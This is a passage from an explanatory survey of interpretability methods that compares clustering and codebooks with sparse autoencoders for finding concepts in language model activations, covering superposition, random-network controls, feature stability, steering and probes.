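| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the codebook and hierarchical clustering never differed by more than 0.015. The codebook's lead was clearer for Llama 2, but it depended on the measure. On news, the codebook affected confidence nearly three times as much as k-means did, but all three methods changed about 35% of the answers. Because all the methods used the same filtered selection of words, the experiment does not show whether the larger data sets that a codebook can handle lead to better concepts.

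Both studies also used other language models to judge the concepts. In the 2026 study, three judges ranked the methods on 50 texts per setting, and the codebook had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. The instructions included a field for each method's name, so the rankings may not have been blind. In Garg and colleagues' study, the codebook averaged 1.89, slightly below fair, and clustering averaged 1.68, on a scale where 1 is poor, 2 is fair and 3 is good. The judges' ratings agreed much less on news than on toxic comments.

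Researchers using a codebook still have to choose the number of concepts. Both studies used 400 entries. In the 2026 study, 400 had a slightly larger effect than 200 or 800 in the one setting tested. Garg and colleagues also measured how many entries the network effectively used, giving less weight to those it rarely used. The effective number was 30 with 50 entries, 139 with 400, and 185 with 1,200. This suggests that most of the extra entries in a very large codebook add little, but it does not identify a correct number of concepts.

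A codebook gives each word just one concept, the same limitation k-means had with image segments. A cluster can have several labels, such as "first name", "footballer" and "German", but each combination of labels needs its own cluster. If words vary independently by ten topics, four parts of speech and two sentiments, describing every combination takes 80 clusters. A method that describes each word as a sum of parts, as sparse autoencoders do, could describe them all with 16 parts.

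## From clusters to directions: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of several directions, ideally one for each property, whereas clusters and codebooks give it a single label. As with those methods, researchers record the hidden activity for many inputs, fit the method without labels, and then work out what the inputs that activate each direction have in common. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) calls sparse autoencoders the predominant approach to decomposing language model activations without labels, although its own method goes back to clusters.

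### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, here an activation vector *x* from another network. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. The encoder calculates a strength for each of *m* directions:

*z* = *f*(*W* *x* + *b*)

The function *f* sets most of the strengths to 0. A common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative value with 0. Another, TopK, keeps only the *K* largest values. The decoder then multiplies each direction *d* by its strength and adds up the results:

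*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + ... + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Training adjusts the weights *W*, the directions and the constants *b* and *c* to reduce

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + ... + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions. TopK limits the number of directions directly, so it does not need the second term. Researchers usually call each learned direction, together with its strength, a feature.

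As a side effect, the penalty in the second term makes the strengths slightly too low. Suppose *x* lies exactly along a direction of length 1, with a true strength of 1. The loss is then (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.1, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.95.

Most sparse autoencoders have far more directions than the layer has units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 units in Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Choosing *λ* or *K* raises the same problem as choosing the number of clusters. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, with no bend in the curve to suggest a best setting. It cites this as some evidence that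 no single decomposition is correct.

### k-means as a limiting case

An autoencoder limited to one direction per vector, at a strength of 1, has the same task as k-means, which is to find the best set of typical vectors. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) calls this the extreme case of sparse coding, the older family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

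The encoder can even select the same centre as k-means. The centre *μ* nearest to *x* has the highest value of *x*·*μ* − ‖*μ*‖²/2, so the encoder needs only *μ* as its weights and −‖*μ*‖²/2 as its constant. In the first section's four-point example, the centres were (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.8). For the point (0.8, 0.2), the two values are 0.34 and −0.05, so the encoder selects the first centre, as k-means does.

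An ordinary TopK autoencoder with *K* = 1 is similar to k-means but lets the direction's strength vary. It can describe (0.9, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.05) by the same direction at different strengths, while k-means might put them in different clusters. The two methods also overlap in practice. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an autoencoder with deliberately few directions as a clustering method to sort sentences from models' written reasoning.

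With more directions active, the autoencoder still divides activation space into regions, one for each set of active directions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) showed that *m* directions can give up to 2^*m* regions with ReLU. With TopK, the limit is the number of ways to choose *K* directions from *m*, which is 161,700 when *K* is 3 and *m* is 100.

Budd and colleagues also worked out that an autoencoder is less accurate than the best method of this general type, which would cluster the vectors and run a separate principal component analysis within each cluster. But that method's directions would mean something different in each cluster, whereas an autoencoder uses the same directions everywhere. In a test on 100 points from three groups, the autoencoder's error was lower than that of k-means but higher than that of k-means with one principal component per cluster.

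### Three properties, eight clusters

The advantage of sums is greatest when properties combine freely. Suppose a layer of three units encodes whether a word is plural, capitalised and French, and each property adds its own direction:

| Word | Plural (1, 0, 0) | Capitalised (0, 1, 0) | French (0, 0, 1) | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | No | No | No | (0, 0, 0) |
| dogs | Yes | No | No | (1, 0, 0) |
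| Dog | No | Yes | No | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dogs | Yes | Yes | No | (1, 1, 0) |
| chien | No | No | Yes | (0, 0, 1) |
| chiens | Yes | No | Yes | (1, 0, 1) |
| Chien | No | Yes | Yes | (0, 1, 1) |
| Chiens | Yes | Yes | Yes | (1, 1, 1) |

The vectors form the corners of a cube. k-means needs eight clusters to describe them exactly, and with three clusters it leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. An autoencoder needs only three directions, and it also shows that "dogs" and "Chiens" share a property, which eight separate labels do not.

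Sums of directions are no more compact than clusters when the categories are mutually exclusive. For example, the logic network's three connectives never occurred together in one premise, so three clusters would describe them as well as three directions. Real activations probably contain both kinds of structure.

### Superposition

In the table, each property has its own unit, so single-unit analysis would work just as well. Researchers use autoencoders because they suspect that language models represent more features than they have units. According to this hypothesis, called superposition, the features share units and their directions overlap. Two units can hold three features, for example, if the directions point 120 degrees apart:

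| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and ignoring negative results. If only A is active, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If A and B are both active, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer still identifies the right two. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

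Neither unit is easy to interpret by itself. Unit 1's activation is −0.5 for both B and C, and unit 2's is 0.87 for B whether or not A is also active. An analyst would call both units polysemantic, even though the layer represents three distinct features.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found a similar arrangement in small networks trained on logical formulas. In their basic design, two units both detect whether inputs 3 and 6 are on. Each adds up the two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. Suppose one of these units also belongs to a pair that detects inputs 2 and 5. If only inputs 2 and 3 are on, the shared unit wrongly becomes active, but its partner in each pair stays off, so the pairs together still give the right answer, much as overlapping bands identified people in the kinship network.

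Adler and colleagues found these codes in the weights without training an autoencoder, so their evidence for superposition does not depend on a method that assumes superposition. However, the evidence comes from small networks with simple tasks, and superposition remains a hypothesis for language models.

### Recovering known features

If the hypothesis is right, an autoencoder's directions should match the model's own. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each vector a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder, setting each to the correct number of directions in total and the correct number active per vector.

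When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

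Autoencoders recover features better when the space is less crowded. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the penalty *λ* was in the right range. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features, especially if a model has many rare features.

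### Grouping the features

A list of directions does not show which of them belong together. Suppose, for example, that the activation vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle, with consecutive days next to each other, so that two numbers describe each day's position. An autoencoder might give each day a separate feature, and nothing in the list would show that Tuesday follows Monday. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in language models by clustering the learned directions and examining each group together.

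In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. To make the graphs readable, they merged features with related meanings into single nodes by hand, so the results again depend on the analyst's judgement about what counts as one concept. Adler and colleagues caution that circuits found with autoencoders and similar methods approximate the model, partly because they leave out some of its features.

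Some features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of words or word pieces, which seems too often for a sparse code. Many of these dense features had such a partner. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent both directions along a line.

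To test whether dense features are an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed the directions these features span from Gemma's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned far fewer dense features, but removing an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The dense features thus reflect something in the layer itself.

The meaning of some pairs changed with the text. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the activity towards one end, the model's continuation often moved towards the matching topic in that text. A language model judged 4% of these continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 71% when it compared them with examples from other texts. A fixed label would mislead readers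 about such a feature, and could do the same for a cluster.

### Recurring patterns across a whole layer

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) went back to whole patterns of activity. They proposed that a network's activity contains recurring patterns that mirror regularities in its training data. Thornton had raised this correspondence as an objection to cluster analysis, but Wu and colleagues use it to look for concepts.

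They developed three methods. For small networks, they cluster each unit's activity separately, write every activation vector as a string of cluster numbers, and merge strings that often follow one another. If they already know where a concept occurs, they average the activity at those places and keep only the units that vary little. If they have no labels, they learn a list of typical patterns by what amounts to k-means, matching each vector to the pattern with the highest cosine similarity instead of the smallest Euclidean distance.

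In a small recurrent network trained to predict letters, the strings from the first method identified the current letter perfectly on test data. This alone is weak evidence of learning, because Kolen's random networks also grouped their activity by recent letters. Wu and colleagues then ran a causal test, which Elman had not done. They replaced the hidden activity with the pattern for A, B or C in the sequence ABCD and gave the network the next letter. The network predicted the letter that would come after it in the real sequence. The hidden pattern therefore determines the prediction, but the test does not show that the boundaries between clusters matter, because the researchers replaced the whole pattern.

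### Clusters against autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a mixture of factor analyzers, which starts from k-means centres and gives each cluster ten directions of its own. This method closely resembles the design that Budd and colleagues had found most accurate. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One cluster covered film genres, and its directions separated fantasy from television series and spy stories. Another contained the word "National", with separate directions for sports leagues and government bodies.

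To test whether the parts affect the model's answers, they used a benchmark that swaps parts of the activity between two inputs. For example, a good swap changes which continent the model associates with a city but not which language it associates with it. The scores for Gemma are percentages:

| What the swap should change | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Cluster centres only | Centres and local directions | Supervised method |
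|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 86 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 59 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 77.9 | 64.9 | 39 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The cluster centres alone did better than the autoencoder for facts about places but much worse for the position of an answer, where the local directions made up the difference. The comparison may favour the clusters somewhat, because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own training examples and took the other methods' scores from earlier work.

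They also estimated how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting each part by its size. The average was 96% for their method and 29% for autoencoders. These figures are hard to compare. Their method splits each vector into only two parts, and annotators judged the local part by whether similar vectors shared a concept. Autoencoders split it into many features, which a language model judged by whether existing descriptions fitted the text.

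Larger concepts still spanned several clusters. For instance, happiness and surprise had separate clusters in a neighbourhood about emotions. For 61% of 670 clusters, at least one of the three nearest clusters had the same theme. Clusters therefore need grouping too, although their positions show which are close.

Clusters and autoencoder features sometimes match. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups words in context by a measure other than hidden activity. It matched its clusters with 259 features that were active in at least 80% of a cluster's examples. Almost all were active in fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters.

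### The untrained-transformer control

Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, which the studies of NETtalk and Elman's network had not done. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of these models with random weights. They randomised everything in some versions and kept the trained word vectors in another.

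The researchers scored each feature by having a language model explain it from texts that activated it. The language model then received texts with certain words marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest model and narrower for the largest. As a further control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

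That control suggests that random models do well because a word that always has the same vector remains recognisable even after many random layers, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. One feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant people at a tennis club or Asics shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain because it responds to the spelling of one word.

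Features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Some of the trained models' features also had accurate explanations despite covering many words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score does not show that a feature results from learning, not that autoencoders fail on trained models. Similarly, if annotators find a cluster of words meaningful, that would not show that the cluster results from learning.

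### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead and left the language model intact. In one version they fixed the directions at random values, and in another the encoder's weights. In a third, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more:

| Autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Interpretability score | Causal editing score |
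|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.88 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | – | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | – | 0.63 |

(The first column is for one type of autoencoder and the other two are for another.)

The results for the third version are less damaging than they seem, because it is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, this is enough to raise its cosine with a real feature from about 0 to about 0.6, and the encoder is trained without restriction throughout. The versions with fully random parts are stricter tests, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

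The random versions came much closer to the fully trained autoencoder on a test that looks for a single feature matching a known concept, such as the topic of a news article. The version with random directions had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Bullinaria had the same problem with spare hidden units. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these random versions.

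### Different runs, different features

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Archetypal SAE* measures this by pairing the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosines between paired directions. For the image network DINOv2, the average was about 0.5 when only the random starting point differed. The paper suggests that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts stay the same and half are new, but the average could also mean that every direction is about 60 degrees from its partner.

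Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* found the same trade-off between k-means and principal component analysis on three image networks. Across different subsets of the images, k-means had an instability of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for principal component analysis, but k-means had a higher reconstruction error on every network.

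*Archetypal SAE* makes autoencoders more stable by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, as k-means centres are. A slightly looser version remained stable and matched the accuracy of ordinary autoencoders.

### Steering and removing features

Researchers can test a feature by adding its direction to the model's activity as it runs. In the best-known example, which Budd and colleagues recount, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model talked about the bridge incessantly. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but the model may not normally use it at that strength. Even random directions gave moderate scores for causal editing.

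Shafran and colleagues compared steering with autoencoder features to steering with cluster centres, which moves the activity part of the way towards a centre. They scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. Steering with cluster centres scored about twice as high as steering with features on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except in one layer. But telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than either.

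Removing a feature gives better evidence that the model normally uses it, particularly if researchers can trace the effect. Sun and colleagues did this for a dense feature in one of Gemma's last layers. The feature lies mostly along directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next, but removing it made the model's predictions more concentrated on a few words. The effect was much larger than for 50 randomly chosen features.

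The researchers suspected that the feature works through normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. A strong feature makes the vector larger, so rescaling shrinks everything else in it and the prediction becomes less certain. Removing the feature had much less effect when they held the scaling factor fixed, which is consistent with this explanation.

Autoencoders also leave out information that models use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The paper argues against the usual comparison, which sets those activations to 0. Doing this harms the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it.

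### Known and unknown concepts

If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a probe trained on labelled examples often works better than a sparse autoencoder. Budd and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that autoencoders did worse than probes on a practical task. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful but will not transform the field, and suspected that researchers had invested too much in them. In Shafran and colleagues' benchmark, the supervised method also beat autoencoders on all four Gemma tasks.

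However, a probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought to label. *Position* (2025) recommends using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, as researchers have done with cluster analysis since NETtalk. The autoencoders would then supply hypotheses to test with other methods.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies this approach in SAEfarer, a tool for finding features related to a classifier's errors. In a model that sorts news articles, one feature responded to sports statistics. The tool collects the articles that activate a feature and shows how often the model classified them correctly. These collections are like clusters, except that an article can belong to many of them. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. The evaluation so far is a pilot with five doctoral students.
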